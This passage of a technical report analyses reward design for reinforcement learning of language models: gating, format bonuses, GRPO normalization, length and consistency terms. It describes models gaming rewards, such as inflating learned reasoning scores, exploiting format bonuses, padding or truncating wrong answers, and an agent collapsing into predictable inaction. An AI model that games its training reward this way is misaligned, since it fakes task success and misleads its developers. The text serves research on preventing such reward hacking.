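format + correct + (correct × reasoning score)

where format and correct are each 0 or 1 and a program is correct only if it passes every test. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 58.5% on a set of coding benchmarks after this training, compared with 54.9% after training on format and correctness alone and 50.4% before any of it.

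On 219 hand-checked pairs of good and bad reasoning about code, the reward model picked the better one only 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Fan and colleagues also tried two looser rules for the first 500 training steps. One added the reasoning score to every program's reward, and the other, a soft gate, multiplied the score by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the hard gate, and addition did worst. Under addition, the reasoning score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stalled. With the gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate.

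Addition failed here even though a wrong program never scored higher than a right one with the same formatting. A well-formatted wrong program could earn at most 2 (1 for formatting, 0 for correctness and 1 for reasoning), and a well-formatted right one earned at least 2 (1 + 1 + 0). Never scoring wrong answers above right ones is therefore not enough to make a reward safe. When all the programs in a group fail, only the reasoning score separates them, and writing an explanation that scores well is usually easier than writing a program that works.

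The hard gate also helps when every program in a group is right. A 0/1 reward then provides no training signal, but the gated score still separates the well-reasoned solutions from the rest.

A large weight can spoil a gated reward, as the formula w/(1 + w) suggests. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models that reason about images. They avoid a learned scorer by comparing the result of each reasoning step with the results in a checked reference solution. The reward is

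0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × matched × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

where "matched" is the share of steps whose results appear, in order, in the reference, and "consistent" is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for its format. Padding a solution with irrelevant steps doesn't help, because it lowers the share that match.

Among right answers, however, most of the reward is for following the reference. Leaving format aside, a right answer earns 0.25 if no steps match and about 1.11 if they all do. Suppose a model can solve a problem 90% of the time by its own method, which shares no steps with the reference, or 25% of the time by the reference method. Its own method averages 0.225 and the reference method 0.278, so training favours the reference method even though it fails three times out of four. Li and colleagues acknowledge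 that a valid alternative derivation may get incomplete credit. The example is extreme, since different methods often share some intermediate results, but it shows why a designer should work out the smallest and largest reward for a right answer before relying on a gate.

### Paying for format

ReCode and StructReward both gate the reasoning term but add the format reward outside the gate, and that reward isn't always small. In ReCode, it is as large as the reward for a correct program. Designers accept this partly because formatting seems too trivial to compete with the main task.

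Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse when it does compete. They consider a reward of α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format and γ for anything else, and count an answer as correct only if it is also well formed. Up to a constant, the reward is then

(α − β) × correct + (β − γ) × well formed

The gradient has two parts. One moves the model towards reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β) × P(correct). The other moves it towards reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with weight (β − γ) × P(well formed).

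With α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, well-formed errors get a small reward. On an easy problem that the model gets right 60% of the time, with 90% of its answers well formed, the weights are 0.54 for correctness and 0.09 for format. On a hard problem that it gets right 1% of the time, the weights are 0.009 and 0.09. Format then has ten times the weight of correctness, although the designer set the format reward at a tenth of the full reward. This is why Zhou and colleagues expect models to exploit format rewards on hard problems with easy formats.

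The format term is less harmful than one would expect from the weights, because once every response to a prompt is well formed, it adds the same amount to all of them and no longer affects training. It is harmful while some responses still break the format, or if keeping to the format changes how the model reasons.

Making β negative does not solve the problem, even though a well-formed wrong answer then loses points, because only the differences between scores matter. With α = 1, β = −0.5 and γ = −1, the well-formed error still scores half a point more than a malformed one, five times the gap in the example above.

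The direct fix is to set β equal to γ, so that format alone earns nothing and neither does a response without it. This is the format-first rule with a 0/1 check. It stops rewarding well-formatted errors, but it treats a correct answer in the wrong layout as a failure, which adds to the verifier's false negatives. If a model answers correctly half the time and independently formats a fifth of its responses properly, only one response in ten earns a reward. Teaching the layout before reinforcement learning begins avoids most of that loss. Li and colleagues do this with 5,000 worked examples, though they also keep the small format reward.

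Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that keeps the format reward but divides each term by how often the model earns it, estimated from the current batch:

(α − β) × correct / P(correct) + (β − γ) × well formed / P(well formed)

On the hard problem above, a correct answer now receives 90 for correctness and 0.11 for format. The pulls towards correctness and format return to the designer's 9-to-1 ratio. But this correction relies on rare events. A batch with no correct answers gives no usable estimate of P(correct), and if the verifier wrongly accepts an answer to a problem the model can't solve, that wrong answer gets an enormous reward.

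### When the model almost never succeeds

The main objection to gates is that they remove all guidance when it is most needed. When every rollout in a group fails, a hard gate gives them all zero, so the model can't learn that some failures were better reasoned than others. Verma concedes this and describes gating as a fix for reward hacking, not for a cold start.

Such groups are common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) counted the prompts for which every rollout failed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, these prompts made up 45.6% of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 82.9% of the harder DAPO-MATH. After a full pass of GRPO over the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

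In these groups a gated reward, like a plain 0/1 reward, gives the model nothing to learn from. A sum would have supplied extra signal, but losing it matters only if that signal steers the model towards right answers. In ReCode, where the scorer was rating explanations of programs that had failed their tests, it apparently did not. In HERO, the method from the previous section that combines a rule with a reward model, most of the gain came from ranking the rejected answers, perhaps because some of them were actually right.

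One group of remedies keeps the gate and raises the success rate. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier problems. H2R adds hints during training and removes them at test time. The prompt for the third part of each problem includes solutions to the first two parts, written by o3-mini. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way solved an average of 16 of the 46 test problems, compared with 10 when the hints came from unrelated problems. Both runs used the same gated reward, so the gain came from the relevance of the hints. This remedy requires problems that divide into useful parts, but it never rewards a wrong answer.

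Another option is to make the gate more lenient early in training. For agents, Verma proposes a graded gate at first and a hard gate once the model sometimes succeeds. This is part of the broader question of changing reward weights during training.

VeriGate uses only the verifier for groups with both right and wrong answers. It uses a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when every rollout fails. For each step, it adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, then normalizes these totals across the group as GRPO does with rewards. Every token in a step gets the step's normalized total as its advantage, so a step has a higher advantage if good steps follow it.

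The ablations are good evidence for restricting a learned scorer in this way. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only, ordinary GRPO | 24.8% |
| Verifier only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, in all groups | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
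| VeriGate's step-by-step advantages, in all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step advantages, only in all-wrong groups | 27.8% |

Replacing the verifier with step scores everywhere was disastrous in one case and harmful in the other. The evidence for using step scores in all-wrong groups is weaker. VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by three points, but more than two thirds of that gain came from a single benchmark, and it beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, by about one point.

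VeriGate also has a drawback that its accuracy figures don't measure. It applies the step scores only to wrong rollouts, so each positive advantage makes part of a wrong answer more likely. Agrawal and colleagues found that the step scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where all-wrong groups are most common. They prove that shifting or rescaling all of a prompt's step totals together leaves the advantages unchanged, which blocks some ways of inflating the score but not padding. A ten-step failure with scores of 0.6 has a total of 6 at its first step, while a five-step failure with scores of 0.9 has only 4.5, so the opening of the longer and worse-rated solution is reinforced more.

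## What group normalization does to small reward terms

Under GRPO, giving a shaping term a small weight does not limit its influence when every rollout in a group is wrong. Designers who worry about a shaping term usually take this precaution, for example by giving 0.01 for neat tags and 1 for a correct answer. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and in an all-wrong group only the shaping term makes those rewards differ.

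### A bonus of 0.01 in an all-wrong group

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, and three of them receive a layout bonus of 0.01. The mean reward is 0.0075 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so each of the three gets an advantage of 0.0025/0.00433 = +0.58, and the fourth gets −0.0075/0.00433 = −1.73. With a bonus of 1, the mean and standard deviation are both a hundred times larger, so the advantages are the same.

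| Reward for the layout | Three wrong answers with the layout | One wrong answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Bonus of 0.01 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Any bonus behind a hard gate | 0 | 0 |

The weight has its intended effect in groups that contain a right answer. Suppose one rollout is right and gets no bonus, two are wrong and get the bonus, and one is wrong and gets no bonus. The standard deviation is 0.43, mostly because of the right answer, so a bonus of 0.01 separates the wrong answers by only 0.023. In the all-wrong group it separates them by 2.31, a hundred times as much. The bonus therefore has the intended weight on problems the model sometimes solves, and a far larger one on problems it never solves.

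Most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 10⁻⁶, it halves these advantages only when the bonus is as small as about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

A result from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, helps to show how strong the push is. When k of the G rollouts in a group are correct and the reward is 0/1, the GRPO update equals

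√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the correct rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones)

where a rollout's direction is the change in the model's parameters that would make it more likely. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.33 when one rollout in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are. The same algebra applies to a fixed bonus in an all-wrong group, with k now counting the rollouts that earn it. If four of eight wrong answers have the tags, the multiplier is 0.5, so the group pushes the model towards tags harder than a group with a single correct answer pushes it towards correctness.

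Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight rollouts are all right or all wrong. These groups have no effect under a 0/1 reward. If a designer adds a bonus, however, each of these groups in which only some rollouts earn it produces a full-strength update based on the bonus alone.

### Why potential-based shaping does not help

Reinforcement learning has a standard method for adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adding the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

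F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, describes an experiment that shows why the penalty for moving back is needed. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

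Adding the shaping reward is guaranteed to leave the task's optimal policies unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let Φ(s) be the potential of s. With the shaping reward, that total becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) adds that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero.

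That condition rules out most of the bonuses in this report. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards over a whole response add up to the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. If every last state has a potential of zero, this total is the same for all rollouts from one prompt, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Potential-based shaping can therefore guide individual steps, but it can't make a complete response with tags score higher than one without them. The guarantee doesn't cover a bonus that does this, however small its weight.

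The guarantee also requires the potential to depend on the state alone. If Φ instead scores the model's own prediction of what it will see next, two models in the same state can have different potentials, and Φ(s) no longer drops out of the comparison between actions. A model can then raise its reward by learning to predict better or by moving to states where there is little to predict.

### The Dark Room experiments

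Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a reward of this kind in preregistered runs. Most used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the model has up to 50 steps. At each step the model predicted some features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The step's reward was λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φ is the prediction's accuracy and λ is the weight, normally 0.1. At that weight, these rewards total at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing the task earns 10.

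The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 49.5% of tasks after ordinary GRPO training and 1.0% after training with the prediction reward. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models fell to zero. The larger two improved at first, then declined until their predictions were always right and they never finished a task. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also issued fewer invalid commands (0.5% against 17.3%), so it looked better behaved on the surface. The paper's title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that seeks to minimize surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

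Wang explains the collapse with a short proposition. In a group where every attempt fails, each total reward is C + λs − p, where C is the shared task reward, s is the accumulated change in prediction accuracy and p is the accumulated penalty for invalid commands. The advantage is then

A = [λ(s − mean of s) − (p − mean of p)] / (σ + ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of λs − p in the group and ε is the tiny constant. If λ times the standard deviation of s is much larger than both ε and the standard deviation of p, this becomes

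A ≈ (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

and λ has cancelled. If the penalties vary much more than the prediction rewards, the advantage depends on the penalties alone, and λ is absent again. The weight matters only when the two are of similar size. If every attempt earns the same prediction reward, the term drops out altogether.

The 0.1 limit on the total gives no protection, because the software normalizes the rewards of individual steps. With four attempts of up to 50 steps each, it pools up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. The advantages in the all-fail groups reached 5 to 9.

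A tenfold change in the weight made no difference to the outcome:

| Weight λ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Tasks completed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

These runs fit the proposition but don't fully test its condition. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for one invalid command is 0.1, ten times the maximum prediction reward per step, so the penalties may have produced much of the variation in some groups. Wang did not record the two contributions separately, and attributes the collapse to the prediction reward mainly because the ordinary GRPO runs had the same penalty and never collapsed.

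The better evidence comes from a run in which Wang changed only the normalization, keeping the prediction reward and the subtraction of the group mean but dropping the division by the standard deviation. The model completed 51.6% of tasks, about the same as the 49.5% baseline. A run with the same change and no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so without the division the reward neither hurt nor helped. The change has to come early, since removing the division after a model had already collapsed brought no recovery in 50 further steps. Fading out the reward likewise worked only when the fading finished before the decline began.

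Results with other algorithms support the same explanation. Training collapsed with GiGPO, which groups individual steps but still divides by each group's standard deviation. It did not collapse with PPO or RLOO, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation, or with REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied as much, and the model finished at 23.4% without ever falling to zero. This suggests that amplified noise is damaging, but that a complete collapse also requires a signal the model can learn to control.

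Most of these results come from single runs of one model family at a quarter of the usual training budget, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between near-zero and normal success is too large to be chance. It also appeared in WebShop, a shopping simulation with graded scores, where the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. Groups in which every attempt fails completely don't form there, because a poor purchase still earns part of the score. A group is vulnerable whenever its task rewards vary little compared with the shaping term.

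### Adding and multiplying: the case of length

Reasoning models often write far more than they need, so designers add a term that favours short responses. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out what group normalization does to this term when it is added to the task reward and when it multiplies it. Let R be the task reward, between 0 and 1, and let S be a length score, also between 0 and 1 and higher for shorter responses. Write μ for a group mean, σ for a standard deviation and σ_RS for the covariance of R and S. With the sum R + λS, the advantage is

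A = [(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS)

The formula compares each response's length score with the average, whether the response is right or wrong. When every response in a group is wrong, R is zero for all of them, so λ cancels, as it did in the Dark Room runs, and the formula reduces to (S − μ_S)/σ_S. The shortest wrong response gets the highest advantage however small λ is, so the model learns to give up quickly on problems it can't solve.

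For the product RS, one writes S as μ_S + (S − μ_S) and subtracts the group mean of RS, which is μ_R μ_S + σ_RS. This gives

RS − mean = μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − σ_RS

and dividing by the standard deviation of RS gives the advantage. The length comparison is now multiplied by R, so it disappears for a response that earns nothing. An all-wrong group has no effect, and in a mixed group all the wrong answers get the same advantage whatever their length. With a 0/1 check this is the hard gate of the previous section, and with a graded reward it works like a smooth gate.

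Multiplying the task reward by S works only if the lowest task reward is zero. If a wrong answer earns −1, the product is −S. Because S is smallest for the longest response, the longest wrong answer gets the highest reward of the wrong answers, and the model is rewarded for padding its errors.

The method itself, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), uses

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

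With α = 0.33, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length and 0.60 at twice that length. Because each answer's length is compared with others in the same group, the model isn't penalized when a hard problem needs long working.

Multiplication removes the amplification from all-wrong groups but leaves it in all-right ones. When every R is 1, the advantage is again (S − μ_S)/σ_S, so which right answers become less likely depends only on length. Li and colleagues therefore discard groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. Nearly uniform groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. If 15 of 16 responses are right and most are of average length, a right answer about 27% longer than average already gets a negative advantage. To choose α, Li and colleagues measured, early in training, how often a fully correct response of average length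 would keep an advantage of at least zero. They took the largest α for which this held in at least 99.9% of cases.

The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The GRPO run had no length term.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer | MATH-500 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
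| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

On a coding benchmark, the same model scored 41.6 with GR³ and 42.4 with GRPO, but used about 30% fewer tokens with GR³. Multiplying the reward by a length term therefore probably makes responses much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy.

Adding a length term to the reward did worse. Li and colleagues found that responses shortened quickly and the task reward fell at every λ they tried. Training collapsed when they used the length term from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. That term never gives a wrong answer a positive bonus, but it penalizes long answers whether or not they are correct, which in effect rewards short wrong answers over long ones.

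One earlier method adds a length penalty only to right answers, but that restriction wasn't enough either. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it left accuracy on the hard AIME problems unchanged at about 41% but cut accuracy on the easier MATH-500 from GRPO's 87.2% to 76.0% at one setting and 60.5% at another. GR³ scored 88.7% on MATH-500. Amplification in all-right groups would explain why accuracy fell on the easier problems, where such groups are most common. It would also explain why answers were only slightly shorter with a penalty setting of 0.2 (1,265 tokens) than with 0.01 (1,349 tokens).

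### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from a different complaint about GRPO. Take a group of two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1 each. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If they are 0 and 2, because the better rollout earned both rewards, the advantages are still −1 and +1. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), developed at the chip company NVIDIA, keeps such cases apart in three steps:

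1. It subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation for each reward separately.
2. It multiplies each result by that reward's weight and adds them up.
3. It normalizes the sums again, this time over the whole batch of prompts.

With equal weights, the totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2 before the last step.

GDPO also changes what happens in a group where every answer is wrong. Correctness contributes nothing, and the layout bonus still normalizes to +0.58 for three answers and −1.73 for the fourth. GDPO applies the weight after this group normalization, so a weight of 0.01 shrinks these values to about +0.006 and −0.017. The weight therefore has an effect again, provided that the batch contains enough groups with both right and wrong answers. If every answer in the batch were wrong, GDPO's last step would scale the bonus back to full size.

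The weight is the only protection, because step 1 still erases the size of the differences within a reward. If a judge model scores four wrong explanations 0.501, 0.501, 0.501 and 0.500, GDPO treats them the same as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues mostly use weights near 1, and with those weights a bonus in an all-wrong group has about as much effect as it does under GRPO.

The GDPO paper's results favour GDPO when the designer wants every reward term. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but formatted 0% of outputs correctly, which is the main evidence against dropping the division.

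In mathematics, Liu and colleagues combined a reward for correctness with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly did. Liu and colleagues therefore advise making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, so that here an answer earns the length reward only if it is correct. The table shows the effect on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

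| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO answers too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO answers too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the condition, training with either algorithm made the model less accurate on AIME. Adding the condition raised accuracy by 4.6 points under GDPO and 3.1 under GRPO, at least as much as changing the algorithm did.

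Verma tried the same idea in the search agent from the previous section, without success. Verma's method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, has the same initials but was developed separately, and it also normalizes each part of the reward within the group. None of its four versions beat the single gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the parts. A good search tends to improve the answer and its grounding but also uses more resources, so after separate normalization the parts conflict and dilute the signal from correctness. The gate also already accounted for the relation between correctness and behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but the runs are weak evidence for it. One version has no recorded score, one crashed, one ran out of memory near step 213, and only the last gave a clear result, having learned nothing by about step 250.

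Wang also tested separate normalization, which limited the prediction reward's contribution to its weight of 0.1. This prevented the collapse, but two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1% on 140 evaluation games, while the matching baselines scored 42.9% and 40.7%. The advantages from the prediction reward were smaller in these runs than in the harmless run without the division, so their size doesn't explain the damage. Wang attributes it to the rescaling itself, which keeps amplifying differences that have almost vanished.

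### Choosing between the remedies

The table applies each remedy to the opening example, in which three of four wrong answers earn a bonus of 0.01. The last column gives Wang's results with the prediction reward on the 140 games; ordinary GRPO without it scored 42.9%.

| Remedy | Advantages in the example | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.58 and −1.73 | 0.7% |
| Hard gate or multiplication | 0 and 0 | not tested |
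| Subtract the mean only | +0.0025 and −0.0075 | 52.9% |
| Skip all-wrong groups | group left out | 40.7% |
| Normalize each reward separately | +0.006 and −0.017, before batch normalization | 27.9% |

**Gating** is the only remedy here that stops a wrong answer from earning the bonus in any group, including mixed ones. It doesn't help when every answer in a group is right, where a gated bonus of 0.01 still produces advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. That is acceptable if the designer is willing to let the bonus decide between right answers, but the loss of accuracy on MATH-500 shows that it can be harmful. Gating also doesn't work for penalties that must apply to failures, such as those for malformed commands.

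**Subtracting only the mean**, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives each reward term the weight the designer chose in every group, including groups where every answer is right. The bonus still favours some wrong answers over others, but slowly. The drawback is that the model learns less from hard problems. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier on the update becomes the square of the standard deviation. Relative to an evenly split problem, a problem with one right answer in 16 has a multiplier 48% as large under GRPO and 23% as large without the division. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. A small term that the designer does want may also go unlearned, as the format did in the tool-calling runs.

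**Skipping all-wrong groups** removes the worst cases but also discards data, between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step in Wang's run. The usual method is dynamic sampling from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Bay and Yearick describe it as discarding groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. If the software applies that test to the total reward, an all-wrong group in which only some rollouts received the bonus has a nonzero standard deviation and stays in training, so the designer has to apply the test to correctness alone.

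The remedies can be combined, and the choice depends mainly on which terms remain outside the gate. If every bonus is gated and there are no separate penalties, all-wrong groups already produce no gradient, so skipping them only saves computation. If some penalties remain outside the gate, dropping the division by the group's standard deviation keeps them at their stated size. No published experiment compares all of these remedies on one task. Wang's runs come closest, but they don't include a gate, which would have little effect there because the prediction reward arrives step by step, before the outcome is known.

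## Rewarding consistency and stability only where they help

A model that changes its answer when someone swaps options A and B is hard to rely on, so designers often add a reward for consistency. But wrong answers can agree with each other as easily as right ones can. When a reference answer exists, the reward can be designed to distinguish these cases. "Consistency" covers four different targets, and a model that keeps repeating the same mistake can meet each of them.

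| Target | Fault it should cure | How a fixed mistake satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning supports the final answer | The working leads to one answer and the model reports another | Faulty working leads to a wrong answer, which the model reports |
| Samples agree | The answer depends on the luck of the draw | A misconception gives the same wrong answer every time |
| The answer survives rewording or reordered options | The model follows wording, position or option letters | The model picks the same wrong option wherever it appears |
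| The answer survives a challenge | The model drops a right answer when a user objects | The model never admits an error |

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a simple way to see the difference. Ask a question in two wordings, and let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. For yes/no questions,

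- accuracy = R + U/2
- agreement = R + D

Agreement can therefore rise when only D increases. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, disabling selected attention heads (components that move information between words) raised agreement from 81% to 93%, while average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 55.5%. By these formulas, R stayed near 52% and D rose from about 28% to 41%.

The formulas also imply that agreement is at least 2 × accuracy − 1, so if a model has 95% accuracy across two wordings, its answers must agree at least 90% of the time. Rewarding correctness on several wordings already encourages agreement on correct answers, so an extra consistency term is useful only if it improves on that.

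### Reasoning that supports the answer

Training on correctness alone can make a model's answers match its reasoning less often. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on questions about images and videos. On MMVU, a set of expert-level video questions, a judge model rated the answer as matching the reasoning in 82.3% of responses before GRPO and 79.7% after it. Because the reward depends only on the final option letter, GRPO makes good reasoning less likely when it ends in the wrong letter and bad reasoning more likely when it happens to end in the right one.

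Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, reward consistency directly. Their model writes code to crop, rotate and enlarge images before it answers, and its reward is

result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

A judge model scores consistency after reading the answer and the last 500 characters of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues multiply this score by correctness because, if the two were added, the model could get a high reward for reasoning that matches an incorrect answer. A well-formatted wrong answer with matching reasoning receives 0.5, all for format, which isn't multiplied by correctness. If all the rewards were added with the same weights, it would receive 1, as much as a right answer with neither good formatting nor matching reasoning.

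Including the consistency term raised the average of seven benchmark scores from 63.59 to 65.68, although the score on a hallucination test fell from 58.20 to 56.66. Zhang and colleagues report no run that added the reward terms instead of multiplying them, so the result supports rewarding consistency but doesn't show that multiplying was necessary. Multiplying also can't make up for a poor scorer. When they included a judge's rating of the whole reasoning process in the same product, the average fell to 62.91, which they attribute to the rating being subjective and easy for the model to exploit.

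Even the consistency term worked only partly. By the end of training, the average result reward was about 0.7 and the average consistency reward about 0.35. If the judge scores only 0 or 1, at least half of the right answers still came with reasoning the judge didn't accept as support.

*GRPO-CARE* (2025) uses a similar gate without a judge model. A slowly updated copy of the model estimates how likely each piece of reasoning is to lead to the correct answer, and a right answer earns a bonus if its reasoning scores higher than that of its peers. The method excludes wrong answers so that training doesn't reinforce consistent but wrong reasoning.

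*OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains a model to judge proposed actions on a computer screen, instead uses a weighted sum of accuracy, format and consistency rewards. Its developers had noticed that the model sometimes gave good reasons for accepting an action and then rejected it. If the model corrects the verdict, it earns both the accuracy and the consistency reward. But it also earns the consistency reward if it keeps the wrong verdict and rewrites its good reasons to fit.

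### A small reward for repeating an error

Huang and colleagues found some evidence in favour of paying for agreement on wrong answers. Their method, ACRE, keeps the reasoning from a rollout, shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again from the same reasoning. It then adds a consistency reward to the usual reward for the first answer:

| The two answers | Consistency reward |
|---|---|
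| Both right | 1 |
| Exactly one right | 0.9 |
| Both wrong and the same | 0.3 |
| Both wrong and different | 0 |

ACRE penalizes reasoning that ends with "the answer is C", because C may be a different option after the answer options are shuffled. On MMVU, the answers before and after the shuffle agreed 49.8% of the time with ordinary GRPO training and 74.6% with ACRE. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%.

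Accuracy was 64.3% with a reward of 0 for repeating an error and 62.9% with a reward of 0.5. A reward of 0.3 beat 0 by only 1.3 points, and the standard error on a score like this would be about 1.5 points even with 1,000 questions. Huang and colleagues also chose the best settings using a benchmark on which they report results. With no reward for repeated errors, ACRE still beat GRPO by 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 points at 0.3, so setting that reward to zero loses little accuracy.

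Under these settings, two matching wrong answers never score higher than a pair with one right answer. They do score higher than two different wrong answers, which matters in groups where every answer is wrong. The experiments measured accuracy and agreement but not confidence, so they can't show whether the remaining errors became more fixed.

### When agreement in error outscores a right answer

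The size of the agreement reward matters more in permutation-aware GRPO. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents this method for models that favour an option because of its position or letter. For tasks with two options, the method samples eight rollouts in each order and pairs them up. A rollout scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus w if it chooses the same content as its partner or minus w if it doesn't. The reward also includes small terms for length and format.

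| Pair | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 + w and 1 + w | 1 + w |
| One right | 1 − w and −1 − w | −w |
| Both wrong | −1 + w and −1 + w | −1 + w |

Two matching wrong answers score higher than a pair with one right answer when −1 + w > −w, or w > 0.5. Zheng and colleagues use a default weight of 1, so matching wrong answers average 0 and a pair with one right answer averages −1.

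This can trap a model on a question it usually gets wrong. Suppose it is right with probability p in one order and, independently, p′ in the other. The pair's average reward is

(a + a′)/2 + w × a × a′, where a = 2p − 1 and a′ = 2p′ − 1

Raising p changes the average reward at a rate proportional to 1/2 + w × a′. With w = 1, this rate is negative whenever p′ is below 25%, so becoming more accurate in one order lowers the average reward.

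### What GRPO optimizes when a reward compares rollouts

GRPO does not actually maximize that average. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that it pursues a different objective whenever one rollout's reward depends on the others. Each rollout then affects its groupmates' rewards, which are part of the mean that GRPO subtracts. Let *own* be the reward a response can expect for itself, and *ext* the total its groupmates can expect given that response. For a group of K rollouts, and leaving aside the division by the standard deviation,

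- maximizing the group's total reward favours responses with a high own + ext
- GRPO favours responses with a high own − ext/(K − 1)

GRPO therefore penalizes a response for raising its groupmates' rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues compare it to a tournament.

In a group of two rollouts, an agreement bonus has no effect under GRPO. GRPO uses only the difference between the two rewards, and adding w to both for matching leaves that difference unchanged. The same is true of any term that gives both rollouts the same amount. In a larger group of K rollouts, such a pairwise term keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight, which is a third for four rollouts, three sevenths for eight, and always less than half.

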